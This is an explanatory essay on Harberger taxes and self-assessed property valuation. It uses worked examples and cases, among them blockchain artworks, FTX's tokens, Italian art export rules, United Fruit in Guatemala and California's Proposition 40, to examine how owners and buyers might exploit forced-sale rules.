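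Claiming races make up 60 to 70 percent of all races in the United States, according to Commonwealth. In one programme at Woodbine, a racecourse in Toronto, Canadian Thoroughbred counted 151 claiming or optional claiming races out of 161. Owners evidently accept forced sales when they can choose whether to enter a horse and at what price. Homeowners would have no such choice under a property tax with forced sales, so the popularity of claiming races is weak evidence of how they would react to one.

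### An artwork that is always on sale

In 2019 the artist and programmer Simon de la Rouviere created a digital artwork called *This Artwork Is Always On Sale*. A program on the Ethereum blockchain records who owns it and enforces a Harberger tax of 5 percent a year, which goes to the artist. If the owner stops paying, the artist gets the work back. A version from 2020 charges 100 percent a year.

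Outland's *Taxation without representation* (2023) reports that by February 2023, the owner of the original had priced it at 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the artist had received about 31.35 ether in fees. The later version was priced at 1 ether and had brought in about 12 ether.

The declared prices must have changed a lot. Even if someone had owned the original continuously since the beginning of 2019, its price must have averaged about 150 ether to produce those fees at 5 percent a year. That is 30 times its price in February 2023. The later version's price must have averaged nearly 4 ether. Because of capitalisation, a work taxed at its full price every year should sell for much less than a similar work taxed at 5 percent, and the later version was indeed cheaper.

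It is harder to tell whether any of these prices were truthful. A digital image produces no income to compare its price with, and the price may depend mostly on what people expect the next buyer to pay. The fee also goes to the artist, and de la Rouviere presents it as patronage, so an owner who wants to support him might deliberately declare a high price and give him the extra tax as a gift. Outland doesn't give the number of sales, which is needed to estimate the probability of a sale and compare it with the tax rate. It is also unclear how actively anyone still trades either version in 2026.

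### Digital land, forecasts and trading fees

Geo Web's *Partial Common Ownership* sets out the same rules for an online register of digital land, where the holders of many parcels pay fees to the network. In practice, the project has softened the forced sale. Its *Land Transaction Types* calls the bidding rules more "owner-forgiving" than the standard version, so Geo Web is not a pure test of the Harberger tax.

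Holders can change their prices at any time, and the fee changes with them. This lets an honest holder keep her declaration up to date, but it also makes a brief overstatement cheap. At a fee of 5 percent a year, a holder could raise the price of a parcel from 100 to 1,000 for a single day at an extra cost of about 0.12. Anyone using declared prices to measure wealth would need to average them over a long period or record them on a date the holder could not predict.

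A prediction market could test honesty better, because the asset eventually has a definite value. *Unihedge* (Corn and Rožman, 2021) describes one for forecasting cryptocurrency prices. Traders own lots under a Harberger tax, and each lot covers a range of possible prices at a future time. The tax from all the lots goes into a prize pool, which is won by whoever then owns the lot whose range contains the actual price.

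If the pool is expected to hold 1,000 and a lot has a 20 percent chance of winning, the lot is worth about 200 before tax. An observer could check whether owners systematically overstate by comparing many declared prices with the later results. However, an owner who wins the pool also gets back the tax she paid into it, minus any platform fees, so if she is almost certain to win, declaring a higher price costs her almost nothing. The tax therefore does least to discourage overstatement for the lots most likely to win.

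*am-AMM* (2024) proposes forced transfers of the right to set and collect fees in an automated currency exchange, a right that is easier to value. Such an exchange is a program that holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. Under the proposal, traders continually bid rent for the right to manage the pool. The highest bidder pays that rent to the people who supplied the currencies, and in return sets the trading fee, up to a limit, and keeps all the fees. Another trader can take over by bidding more.

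The manager therefore can't keep the right by naming a very high sale price, as an owner might under a low Harberger tax. She has to offer more rent than anyone else and pay it for as long as she stays. The right is easier to value than many other assets because it produces a steady flow of fees, several professional traders can estimate its worth, and nobody is likely to become attached to it. *am-AMM* proves that, under certain assumptions, such a pool would attract more currency than one with a fixed fee.

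## How do owners and buyers exploit the rules?

Owners can lower their tax by making an asset useless to everyone else, and buyers can use the forced sale as a threat. Designers have proposed remedies for most of these abuses. Some protect owners by making a sale at a low price less likely, but this also removes the main reason not to understate an asset's value.

In *The Use and Limits of Self-Valuation Systems*, the legal scholar Richard Epstein (2014) argued that such schemes must, at minimum, "bite both ways". Punishing owners who undervalue their property does no good if they can overvalue it freely, and vice versa. The rules must also restrain whoever forces the sale, and Epstein thought it much harder to restrain both sides of a market than one.

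The threat of a forced sale doesn't by itself deter people from overstating values. Hemel (2019), in *Audits, Markets, and Patents*, gives the example of a taxpayer who donates a couch worth $500 and claims a deduction for $1,000. A right to buy the couch for $1,000 wouldn't expose him, because nobody would pay that much for it. A Harberger tax penalizes overstatement by charging owners a yearly tax on the value they declare.

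In *Taking Compensation Private* (2006), Bell and Parchomovsky suggest an additional penalty for cases where a government wants to take land. The owner names a price, and the government either pays it or doesn't take the land. If it doesn't, she may not sell for less than that price, adjusted for changes in house prices, for the rest of her life, and her property tax rises or falls with the price she named. An owner who named $150,000 for the printing workshop could not then accept $120,000. But the ban blocks sales that would benefit both sides, and it doesn't deter an owner who never intends to sell from naming too high a price.

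Under a Harberger tax, the only restraint on buyers is that they must pay the declared value. This protects an owner whose declaration covers everything she would lose. If it doesn't, a buyer can hurt her or threaten to. The buyer may also be a government, and *Self enforcing protocols property tax*, a 2009 post on the blog Offsetting Behaviour, warns that an unscrupulous one could use its right to buy to make its opponents pay more tax. It might, for instance, buy from them whenever their declarations were slightly low, while ignoring much lower ones from its supporters.

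### Making an asset useless to others

If few people want an asset, its owner can safely declare a low value. Hemel expects "fewer front decks and more finished basements", because outsiders can't easily see a basement. A more determined owner might modify her printing presses so that only she could run them.

Posner and Weyl reply that sabotage would not normally be profitable. Under the low tax rates they propose, owners would overstate their assets' values, so they would profit from any sale and want more buyers.

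This is true of minor sabotage but not always of severe sabotage. The owner in the earlier example values her asset at 120 and meets a buyer in one year out of ten. The honest tax rate was 4 percent when buyers' values ranged from 0 to 200. The table shows what happens at half that rate if she can reduce the asset's value to buyers without reducing its value to herself.

| Highest value to any buyer | Her best declaration | Her expected payoff |
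|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 117.8 |
| 180 | 132 | 117.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 118.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 120.0 |

An owner who sabotages her asset a little to deter buyers loses some profitable sales. If she makes it worthless to everyone else, she can declare a value of zero, pay no tax and keep it. Few assets can be ruined so selectively, but owners would be tempted even at a tax rate well below the one that leads them to declare honestly.

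Posner and Weyl would prohibit the worst cases by law, and they point out that evicted tenants face similar temptations now. Ordinary neglect is harder to prohibit. Posner and Weyl plan to monitor and subsidise upkeep, which Hemel considers perhaps the scheme's "most nightmarish aspect" to administer. Officials would have to inspect lawns, paint and roofs, even though self-assessment was meant to replace inspectors. Posner and Weyl hope that sensors and street photographs will eventually replace these inspections, but concede that an owner could improve the outside of a building while hiding flaws inside.

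Hemel expects them to answer that a low tax would discourage too little maintenance to require monitoring. Even then, he argues, American taxpayers would spend millions or even billions of hours listing and revaluing their possessions.

When a buyer asks to inspect an asset, the owner learns that someone is interested and could raise her price. Posner and Weyl would let the buyer freeze the price by paying perhaps 1 percent of it, which he would get back if she had clearly misrepresented the asset. The fee, $1,000 for a workshop declared at $100,000, would put off buyers who expected only a small gain, making it slightly safer for owners to understate values. If the fee went to the owner, she could also profit from a building that looked better than it was, as long as she made no false claims about it.

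### Taking one part of a set

Posner and Weyl describe an artwork in three panels. Each panel is worth $1 million to its owner on its own, but the set is worth $10 million. Losing one panel would leave her with two worth $2 million in total, so she would need $8 million in compensation. (Posner and Weyl say at least $9 million.) If she declared $8 million for each panel, she would pay tax on $24 million and deter a buyer willing to pay $11 million for the set.

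Suppose she instead declares a third of $10 million for each panel. A buyer with no interest in art can take one for $3.3 million and declare $7.5 million for it. She is better off paying that than leaving the set incomplete, and he makes about $4.2 million. At a tax rate of 5 percent, holding the panel for a week costs him about $7,200. She could refuse and wait for him to tire of paying the tax, but her set would remain incomplete in the meantime.

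The obvious remedy is to let her declare one price for the whole set. She can then honestly declare $10 million, and nobody can take a single panel. But the declaration no longer gives a value for each part, and owners could also bundle unrelated assets. If someone declared a single price of $1 million for ten workshops, a buyer who wanted one would have to pay for all ten. Fewer buyers could afford that, so she could understate the value more safely.

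Posner and Weyl think few owners would go this far. An owner who undervalued her whole estate might lose everything to a raider who would sell it off in pieces, and one who valued it correctly would miss profitable sales of individual items. Weyl was less certain two years later. In *RadicalxChange Academic Agenda* (2019), he lists open questions about the scheme, including whether owners could use large bundles to block buyers who can't borrow enough, and which tax rate should apply to a bundle of different kinds of assets.

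Owners of some sets need to declare more than one price. In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, a collector has the last two bottles of a rare wine. She would sell one for $10,000, but would want $100,000 for the other once the first was gone. They suggest that she declare, say, $15,000 for one bottle and $120,000 for both, and pay tax on the $120,000. But she could then raise the single-bottle price to $60,000 without paying any more tax. The tax penalizes her only for overstating the total, so she can hold out for a high price on the first bottle as freely as any untaxed owner. The system also becomes unwieldy for larger collections, since ten related items form 1,023 combinations.

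A more common set is a building and the land under it. *Mobile Home Parks, Harberger Auctions, and The Hold-Up Problem* (Greg, 2025) considers a 7 percent tax on declared land values that leaves buildings untaxed. An owner declares her land at $10,000 and builds an $80,000 house on it. An investor then offers $20,000 for the land. If the rules let her refuse by raising her declaration, she must either double her tax or lose the land with the house on it. To be safe from such offers, she would have to declare about $90,000 and pay $6,300 a year instead of $700, so a tax meant only for land would fall on her house as well.

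Greg, who grew up in a mobile home, compares this with American mobile home parks. Residents own their homes but rent the ground, and moving a home costs more than $10,000, so a new park owner can raise the rent sharply. An official could protect the homeowner by setting a fair price for the building. But Greg argues that an assessor who can value the building separately has in effect valued the land too, and the government could tax the land at that value without a forced sale.

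Bundles do not help when the parts of a set belong to different people. The value of a house depends on what the neighbours do with their land, and zoning and other land-use rules now manage much of this dependence. In *Property Attachments*, Fennell (2019) argues that Posner and Weyl's scheme would be unworkable unless it took account of these connections. She accepts that it would make it easier to assemble land into valuable new combinations, but argues that it could also break up valuable existing ones. Weyl welcomed her essay for identifying a problem that existing proposals did not address, and suggested a hierarchy of leases that would restrict how holders used their land.

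### Buying to cause damage

Greg also worries that a large company could buy a small competitor's headquarters or factory just to shut it down. Suppose the workshop's owner would accept $100,000 if she had time to move her presses, but a sudden move would cost her another $15,000 in lost business. She therefore declares $115,000. A rival printer buys the workshop at that price, closes it and resells the building for $90,000. He loses $25,000 on the building, but if her closure brings him $80,000 in extra profit, he still gains $55,000 overall.

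Posner and Weyl discuss the similar fear that rich people would torment their enemies by buying their jewellery. They answer that an owner who has declared her true value is fully compensated, so the purchase does her no more harm than an offer at her own asking price would today. The same is true of the printer, but her customers are not compensated for having one fewer printer to choose from. A competition authority could forbid such purchases, although it would have to judge each buyer's motives.

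Delaying the transfer is a better remedy. Posner and Weyl would give owners a few months to move out. With time to reopen nearby, the printer could declare $100,000 instead of $115,000, saving $750 a year at a 5 percent tax rate. Her rival would also gain much less from buying. The delay doesn't weaken her incentive to be honest if the price is fixed as soon as the buyer claims the workshop. But it makes the forced sale less useful to buyers in a hurry, such as a trader who needs a van before Christmas. The outgoing owner also has little reason to look after the asset while she waits.

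Owners who need more certainty could declare a period of up to a year or two for keeping the asset. Under Posner and Weyl's plan, buyers would get a last chance to buy before the period began. After that, the owner could raise her declaration but not lower it. A buyer could still claim the asset at its current price, but would have to wait until the end of the period to receive it. The owner would pay tax on the sale price until then, and could not accept money to leave early.

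Harberger's 20 percent premium would give the printer little protection, because she would declare less to allow for it and her rival would pay the same amount as before. If 5 percent of buyers' visits each year led to an offer of her true price or more, the honest tax rate would have to rise to 6 percent to offset the lower declaration. The premium mainly helps owners who have made a mistake or whose property has recently risen in value.

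The premium would restrain buyers more if it went to the government. A buyer would then pay $120,000 for an asset declared at $100,000, with $100,000 going to the owner and $20,000 to the government. But someone who valued the asset at $115,000 would no longer buy it. Fewer forced sales would also make it safer for owners to understate values unless the government lowered the tax rate.

### Low rates and exemptions

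Posner and Weyl would protect heirlooms with a very low tax rate, since they should seldom change hands. If a ring is worth $5,000 to its owner and the rate is 0.1 percent, she can declare $50,000 and pay only $45 more a year in tax. She is then very unlikely to lose the ring, but she has declared ten times what it is worth to her.

Low rates also give people a reason to misclassify their possessions. Posner and Weyl would ask for some proof that an item was an heirloom, and would use only a few broad categories. They warn that if the rate for a narrow category depended on how often its assets sold, owners could declare high prices to slow sales and lower the rate.

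Hemel adds that people might move their money from listed shares, which trade often, into paintings by an artist who has gone out of fashion. Charging the same rate on everything wouldn't solve this, because an owner could still understate the value of a painting that nobody was likely to buy.

A complete exemption prevents abusive purchases, but the owner no longer declares a value. Posner and Weyl's 2016 draft excludes people's labour and intellectual property because the incentives there are more complicated. Exempting homes would be popular, but people could then avoid the tax by putting more of their wealth into houses. The government would also lose owners' valuations of assets for which market prices are often a poor guide.

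### Attachment and shortage of cash

An owner who values her home above its market price must pay more tax to keep it. Suppose two neighbours own similar houses with a market price of $300,000. One would sell for that amount, but the other has lived in hers for decades and would want $360,000. At a 5 percent tax rate, an honest declaration costs her $3,000 a year more than it costs her neighbour. A business also pays extra if its customers would not follow it to a new address.

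Posner and Weyl doubt that strong attachments are common. Like Weyl and Zhang, they also expect the scheme to weaken them, much as car sharing may make people less attached to their cars. Fennell accepts that attachments may depend partly on the property system but thinks continuity is also valuable in itself. Nobody has tested how quickly people would adapt, and current owners would pay the higher tax in the meantime.

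*In Defense of the Fee Simple* (Wyman, 2017) argues that an owner who can't afford the tax may instead declare less than her property is worth to her, and then receive too little when someone buys it. If the printer had only $3,500 available for tax, she could declare at most $70,000 at a 5 percent rate. Anyone could then buy a workshop worth $100,000 to her for $70,000, leaving her $30,000 worse off.

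Posner and Weyl answer that the tax would make property much cheaper to buy. If a 10 percent tax reduced prices by two-thirds, an owner would pay a little over 3 percent of the property's current value each year. They compare this with roughly 6 percent for property tax and mortgage payments on a typical American house. The comparison is reassuring for future buyers, but a pensioner who has paid off her mortgage would gain nothing from lower mortgage payments and would lose most of her home's sale value.

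They also suggest that private insurers could pay an owner's tax in return for a share of the gain if the property sold. But if someone else pays the tax, it no longer discourages her from overstating the property's value. The insurer would have to limit the value she could declare, and it would need its own valuation to set a sensible limit.

### Raising the price before a bid

If owners can change their declarations at any time, they can declare a low value and raise it when a serious buyer appears. Suppose the printer declares $60,000 for eleven months, then hears that a developer is interested in her street and declares $140,000 for the last month. If tax accrues daily at 5 percent a year, she pays about $3,300, compared with $5,000 for declaring her true value of $100,000 all year. The developer would also have to pay her $140,000 to force a sale that month.

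If the price is fixed when a buyer makes a claim, the owner can't raise it afterwards, but she can still raise it beforehand if she hears a rumour that a claim is coming. Posner and Weyl's fixed ownership periods would make this more expensive, because she couldn't lower the price again until the period ended. With 18 months left, raising it by $80,000 would cost her $6,000 in extra tax.

Another remedy is to charge back taxes on sudden increases. By declaring $60,000 instead of $100,000, the printer saves $2,000 a year in tax. If she raises her declaration to $100,000 when a buyer approaches and must pay the past year's tax on the increase, she loses $2,000 of those savings. If buyers approach only once in 20 years, she keeps the other 19 years' savings, or $38,000. The charge would have to equal 20 years of tax on the increase to cancel her gain.

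Such a heavy charge would be unfair to an owner whose property had really become more valuable, perhaps because a railway station had opened nearby. She would pay tax on the extra value for years before it existed. To avoid the charge she might put off updating her declaration, which would make the register less accurate.

Owners have the least reason to declare honestly if they can raise their declarations after seeing a bid, as under Kaldor's amendment. Hemel reports that the legal scholar Saul Levmore later suggested letting owners stop a forced sale by paying more property tax. That would protect homeowners who are attached to their homes from hostile buyers, but it has the same weakness as Kaldor's version unless the extra tax is very large.

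### The case for keeping the right to refuse

Wyman objects more broadly to abandoning the fee simple, the permanent form of ownership that covers over 99 percent of privately owned land in the United States. She argues that Posner and Weyl have not shown that land is badly misallocated on a large scale, that owners' right to refuse to sell is the cause, or that the benefits of their reform would exceed its costs. Restrictive planning rules could explain much of the shortage of building land. Developers can also already deal with holdouts by building around them or by buying through secret agents, as Disney did to assemble the land for Disney World.

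Permanent ownership also has economic advantages. It encourages investment, is fairly easy to value, and leaves decisions to people who know their land. Wyman adds a moral argument that the right to refuse a sale protects owners from the whims of others and gives them more control over their lives. She thinks this would matter even if forced sales made land use more efficient. Posner and Weyl say that people who care deeply about a home can protect it by declaring a high value. But Wyman thinks people should be free to decide whether to sell at all, and under the scheme owners would have to pay for that freedom every year.

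The economic part of the dispute can be tested, and Posner and Weyl acknowledge that only evidence can show whether their system would work well. Little evidence existed when they wrote. Epstein had observed in 2014 that no active property market was trying such a scheme, even as an experiment, despite widespread dissatisfaction with official valuations.

Wyman also doubts that governments would set the right tax rates. Posner and Weyl want a mechanical rule to set rates based on how often assets sell, but she thinks it unrealistic to expect American politicians to leave the taxation of people's homes to an algorithm. Developers would lobby for higher rates, which make land cheaper to assemble, while homeowners would lobby for lower ones. Owners would then understate their property values if developers had more influence, or overstate them if homeowners did.

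## Does it work for very large or unique holdings?

The threat of a forced sale deters an owner from undervaluing a holding only if some buyer is willing and able to pay more than the declared value. If a holding is worth more than any buyer can or will pay, its owner can declare a figure just above that limit without risking a forced sale. Very large holdings can also be overvalued, because the price at which a few units trade may greatly overstate what all of them would fetch.

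### The limit set by buyers' means

Suppose a holding is worth 50 billion to its owner, and the richest buyer can raise 1 billion. At a tax rate of 5 percent, an honest declaration costs her 2.5 billion a year. If she declares just over 1 billion, she pays about 50 million and is equally safe from a forced sale. She has little reason to go lower, because declaring 900 million would save another 5 million a year but expose her to a loss of 49.1 billion. She would come out ahead on average only if the yearly chance of a purchase were below about 1 in 10,000.

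An owner whose holding is worth 5 billion would normally declare just over 1 billion too. The register then shows the same figure for both owners, so an official learns only that each holding is worth more than 1 billion.

Changing the tax rate doesn't help. By Weyl and Zhang's condition, the honest rate here is zero, because nobody can pay the true value. With no tax, the owner can declare 50 billion or 500 billion without losing anything. Plassmann and Tideman's tax schedule also lets her overstate the value without loss, because it doesn't tax the part of a declaration above what any buyer could pay.

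A buyer may value a very large holding highly but lack the money to buy it. *Liquid Price of Anarchy* (2015), a paper on auctions, uses a measure proposed by Dobzinski and Paes Leme that counts a buyer's valuation only up to his budget. Someone who values the holding at 50 billion but can raise only 1 billion counts as a buyer at 1 billion. The paper mentions Eastern European privatisations and American spectrum auctions as sales large enough to exhaust bidders' cash.

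### When selling everything lowers the price

An investor owns 100 million units of an asset that last traded at 10, and she reports wealth of 1 billion. If she has to accept 5 each to sell them all, she gets 500 million. The last price was real, but it applied only to the few units in that trade.

Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, criticise the standard accounting practice of multiplying a holding by its market price. Selling pushes the price down, so 10 percent of a company is worth less than ten times as much as 1 percent. They would value a holding at what its owner could expect from selling all of it gradually. Their estimate of the fall in price by the end of the sale is

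I = Yσ√(Q/D)

where Q is the number of units sold, D the number that change hands on a normal day, σ the asset's daily volatility, and Y a constant close to 1. The earlier units sell at better prices, so the average loss is only two-thirds of I. The table applies this to the 100 million units, with a daily volatility of 5 percent and Y equal to 1. The seller limits herself to a fifth of normal daily trading.

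| Units traded on a normal day | Time needed to sell | Fall in price by the end | Total proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5 days | 5% | 967 million |
| 25 million | 20 days | 10% | 933 million |
| 6.25 million | 80 days | 20% | 867 million |

If only 1 million units traded each day, the formula would give a price fall of 50 percent, from 10 to 5. Caccioli and colleagues consider the formula valid only for falls of up to about 20 percent. Even with a 50 percent fall, the formula would put the proceeds at 667 million, because only the last unit would sell for as little as 5.

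The square root in the formula has strong support for ordinary shares. Under this square-root law, price impact grows with order size raised to the power 0.5. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested it using eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 datasets on individual stocks, they measured an average power of 0.489, and the small shortfall was about what their method would produce if the law held exactly. But they studied only actively traded stocks, and a private firm or an obscure token has no comparable trading record.

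Debt makes the error more serious. If the holder of the 100 million units owes 900 million, her reported net wealth is 100 million. If the price fell 15 percent by the end of the sale, her proceeds would be 900 million, and she would have nothing left after repaying the debt.

### Why forced sales of single units don't test the whole

Suppose anyone can buy single units from this holder at her declared price of 10. Each purchase shows that somebody wanted one more unit at that price, but not that buyers exist for all 100 million. If she expects the whole holding to fetch only 5 per unit, she'll gladly sell a few at 10.

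The rule does stop her from declaring 2, because people would quickly buy units to resell for more. It therefore protects a tax office against a low unit price but offers little protection against an inflated total. Making her sell the whole holding for 1 billion wouldn't help either, since nobody would buy it. She may be willing to pay the extra tax if a high figure is worth enough to her, as it would be if she wanted to borrow against the holding.

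### FTX and its tokens

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX borrowed in this way. Its token, FTT, mainly gave customers lower trading fees. According to *FTX Collapse* (2022), FTX, its sister trading firm Alameda and associated companies held the vast majority of the tokens, let only a small share circulate, and used FTT as collateral for loans. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) dates the first doubts about FTX's solvency to 2 November 2022. FTT's price fell sharply on 8 November, and FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy three days later.

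The courts later examined three related tokens, MAPS, OXY and SRM. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* reports that the FTX group held over 95 percent of each, while only about 3 percent of the supply traded freely. At face value, these holdings made up 53 percent of the group's assets. Three creditors said the tokens FTX held for them were worth more than $800 million in total. In 2024 the bankruptcy court found the tokens worth almost nothing, applying discounts of 100 percent to MAPS and 99.9 percent to OXY. The district court upheld the bankruptcy court's decision on those two tokens.

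The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes opposing experts who agreed that the market price of SRM tokens needed a discount but disagreed about whose sales to count. Both used the same model. One included the FTX group's very large holding and calculated a discount of about 58 percent, while the other counted only his client's tokens, included futures trading, and calculated about 12 percent. The court agreed that a proper valuation had to include the group's holding. Even an honest owner would struggle to declare the value of such tokens, because it depends on what a much larger holder does.

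Price impact doesn't explain the whole loss. Contracts prevented the sale of most of the tokens for months or years, and FTX's own expert thought the tokens had no fundamental value.

Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, described the underlying method in an interview a few months before the collapse. Someone creates a worthless token, keeps nearly all the supply, lets a few people trade the rest, and borrows against the market value of what she kept. Suppose she keeps 97 million tokens while 3 million trade at 10 each. She can declare her holding at 970 million without fearing a forced sale. A 5 percent tax would cost her 48.5 million a year, which she might happily pay if the declaration helped her borrow 500 million she never intended to repay.

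### Assets worth most to their present owner

A sale can also be impossible because no buyer values the asset as highly as its owner does. Suppose a factory is worth 50 million to a company that owns the plant next door, but only 20 million to anyone else. The company can safely declare just over 20 million, however rich the buyers are. The factory stays with the owner who values it most, so its use doesn't suffer. The declared value is also a reasonable estimate of what the factory would sell for, although it understates what the company would lose without it.

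Control of a company is often valuable in this way. Suppose a founder owns 60 of a company's 100 shares. Each share is worth $10 million to her as an investment, and control is worth another $200 million, so her stake is worth $800 million. If she divides that value equally and declares about $13.3 million per share, a rival can take away her majority by buying 11 shares. She would receive $147 million but lose $310 million in investment value and control. To cover that loss, she would have to declare about $28 million per share, or $1.7 billion for the whole stake. A single price for all 60 shares prevents a rival from buying only 11, as it did for the artwork in three panels, but then only someone who can raise the full price can test it.

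A government may be the buyer with enough money for an important patent. In *A Harberger Tax on Patents*, a post on his blog Arpitrage, Arpit Gupta proposes that drug companies declare the value of their patents, update it over time and pay tax on it. The government could buy a patent at the declared value and let anyone make the drug. Charities or other firms might also have the right to buy at that price. The tax on all patents would help pay for these purchases. His example is new obesity drugs, which cost about $1,300 a month but much less to produce.

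Because the government wants cheap drugs, a company has a reason to overstate a patent's value. Suppose a patent is worth $20 billion to its owner, and the government would pay up to $30 billion. At a 5 percent tax rate, declaring nearly $30 billion adds about $500 million a year to the company's tax bill, but the company gains almost $10 billion if the government buys. Overstating is therefore profitable if the yearly chance of a purchase is above 5 percent. If the government rarely buys, the company does better to understate, as Taiwan's landowners did.

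### Italian art at the border

Italy has applied a similar right to works of art. When an owner applies for permission to export a work permanently, the culture ministry can buy it at the value she declared. *Sentenza 51/2026*, a ruling by Italy's constitutional court, explains that she can prevent the purchase by giving up the export before the ministry notifies her of its decision. Officials used to treat giving up the export as a permanent commitment, but since 2025 they have limited it to five years.

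Like Kaldor's amendment, this right to withdraw makes a low declaration much less risky. Suppose a painting would sell for €1 million abroad and €400,000 in Italy, and its owner declares €300,000. If the ministry moves to buy it at that price and she withdraws in time, she keeps a painting worth €400,000 in Italy, though she can't sell it abroad for five years.

There is also no yearly tax to discourage a high declaration. Owners have a reason to declare less because most old works valued below a threshold can leave the country under a simpler procedure. The threshold was €13,500 until a 2026 law raised it to €50,000 for everything except books, according to the Italian Ministry of Culture (2026). The right of compulsory purchase, which is meant to deter owners from understating values, applies only above the threshold, so an owner can avoid it by declaring a low enough value.

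Officials have to check the declarations in other ways. For works below the old threshold, the Italian Ministry of Culture required evidence such as an invoice, an auction record or a catalogue estimate. The ministry can still protect a cheap work if it is culturally important, and the court gave this as one reason for upholding the threshold.

The case concerned an eighteenth-century painting worth about €11,000, which an Irish company had bought in Germany and brought to Italy for technical tests. When the company tried to take it out, the ministry ordered a compulsory purchase, although the painting was below the threshold. The ministry cancelled the order in September 2025 while the case was pending. The court held that owners of such works should be able to register them on arrival, so that works passing through Italy could leave freely.

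A museum's interest in a painting has little to do with whether its declared price is too low. The ministry might buy an important work at a fair price and ignore an undervalued one that no museum wants. Its purchases can protect heritage without showing whether other declarations are honest.

### United Fruit and the power to resist

Even a government with the money and legal power to buy may not be able to enforce the sale. In the early 1950s the United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, was Guatemala's largest landowner. A 1952 law let the government redistribute uncultivated land from large estates, and in 1953 it took 233,973 acres of the company's land at Tiquisate. Time reported that the government offered $594,572, or $2.54 an acre, in 25-year bonds paying 3 percent interest. According to the Texas Observer (2006), the compensation matched the value United Fruit had declared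 each year for tax.

United Fruit's valuations rose as soon as they determined its compensation instead of its tax. At the time of the offer, its unofficial figure was $11.5 million. In 1954 the United States government formally claimed $15,854,849 on its behalf, as Time reported, which was almost 27 times the offer. The Nation's *When the United Fruit Company Tried to Buy Guatemala* gives higher figures, $1,185,000 offered and $19,355,000 claimed, which probably include later seizures. The company had reason to declare too little for tax and to claim too much afterwards, so neither its tax declaration nor its later claim is a reliable measure of the land's true value.

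The land may also have been worth much more to United Fruit than to other buyers. Time described over half of it as woods and brush, but the company kept such land in reserve to replace plantations ruined by disease. The $594,572 in bonds was also worth less than the same amount in cash. At a discount rate of 6 percent, a 25-year bond paying 3 percent is worth about 62 percent of its face value.

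United Fruit had not declared its values under a Harberger tax. Its low declarations were profitable while a purchase at those prices seemed unlikely, but under the land reform the government offered those prices for its land. The company asked Washington for help, and in June 1954 a coup organised by the CIA overthrew President Jacobo Árbenz. The new government ended the land reform. The coup was motivated by American fear of communism as well as the compensation dispute. But an owner with such allies could expect to keep its land even if a buyer offered the declared value, which makes a low declaration safer.

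### Buying in groups or in slices

If no single buyer can afford a holding, several can pool their money, as Kaldor suggested in Santiago. If the owner of the 50 billion holding declares just over 1 billion, two buyers who can each raise 600 million could buy it together at an enormous profit. To be safe, she must declare more than the largest group could raise. If that is 10 billion, she declares just over that amount, still leaving four-fifths of the value undeclared.

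Borrowing should raise the limit further, since an asset worth 50 billion is excellent security for a loan of 10 billion. But a lender needs to be confident of selling the asset if the borrower defaults, which is hard when few people could buy it. Groups of buyers also take time to form, and the owner may hear about them and raise her declared value.

Another remedy is to let buyers take a fixed fraction of the holding. Suppose a holding is worth 50 billion, and anyone can buy 2 percent of it for 2 percent of its declared value. If the owner declares the full 50 billion, a slice costs 1 billion, which the richest buyer can afford. If she declares only 1 billion, he can buy the same slice for 20 million. Understating is therefore risky again, even though no buyer could afford the whole holding at its true value.

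The tax rate has to fall as well, because she pays tax on the whole declaration but can lose only a slice. Let φ be the fraction that a buyer can take. She declares honestly when

τ = φ × q(v)

If φ is 2 percent and each year there is a 50 percent chance that someone would pay the true value of a slice, the rate that leads the owner to declare honestly is 1 percent. At 5 percent, she would still understate the value.

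Slices work best for holdings that divide easily and bring no control. If a private firm is worth 50 billion, a buyer may pay much less than 1 billion for 2 percent of it, because the founder can ignore him. If he would pay only 700 million, the owner can declare just over 35 billion for the whole firm without risking a sale. A painting can't be divided without changing what the buyer gets. The price of a slice also doesn't show how far the price would fall if the whole holding were sold. One percent of the 100 million units might easily sell for 10 million, even if the whole holding would fetch only 500 million.

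### Valuing private companies for a wealth tax

Governments that tax wealth have to value large private holdings without a forced sale. California's Proposition 40, which went to a vote in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires. Under the measure's text, in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the valuation of a private business starts with its book value plus 7.5 times its average annual profit over three years, and the owner is taxed on her share of that total.

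Suppose a company has a book value of $2 billion and an average profit of $400 million. The formula values it at $5 billion, so a founder with 30 percent of the shares would owe $75 million. But the measure presumes that her share of the company is at least as large as her share of the votes. If she has 60 percent of the votes, the tax would double to $150 million. If investors had put money into the company within the previous two years at a valuation of $20 billion, that valuation would replace the formula's lower figure, and she would owe $600 million.

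The taxpayer could challenge these presumptions with a certified appraisal, but only with clear and convincing evidence that they were substantially wrong. The tax authority could do the same if they were too low. The measure therefore still relied on official valuation in the hardest cases. An investment round is also a limited test of a company's value, because investors who buy 5 percent show only what they will pay for that stake.

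The text ruled out using the price that a forced sale would produce. It also prohibited any discount that would value part of an asset below its proportional share of the whole. This prevents an obvious form of avoidance, in which families divide a company into small stakes and claim a discount on each. But it also means that a 10 percent stake must be valued at no less than a tenth of the company, even if a buyer would pay less.

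Voters rejected the measure by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). They also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Nobody has tested the measure's valuation rules in practice, and the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of them because much of the campaign concerned whether billionaires would leave California.

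### Paying the tax in shares

A government could avoid valuation by taking the tax in shares. If it takes 5 percent of a founder's shares, it receives 5 percent of her stake whatever the company is worth. She gains nothing by misstating the value, but the government doesn't learn the value, so this method is less useful for measuring wealth than for collecting tax.

Proposition 40 included a similar option for people whose tax bill would have exceeded the value of all their publicly traded assets. They could have put off the tax on their other assets and paid the state 5 percent of whatever they later withdrew from those assets. A founder who sold shares for $400 million would then have paid $20 million, based on the actual sale price. If the company had failed before she withdrew anything, she would have paid almost nothing.

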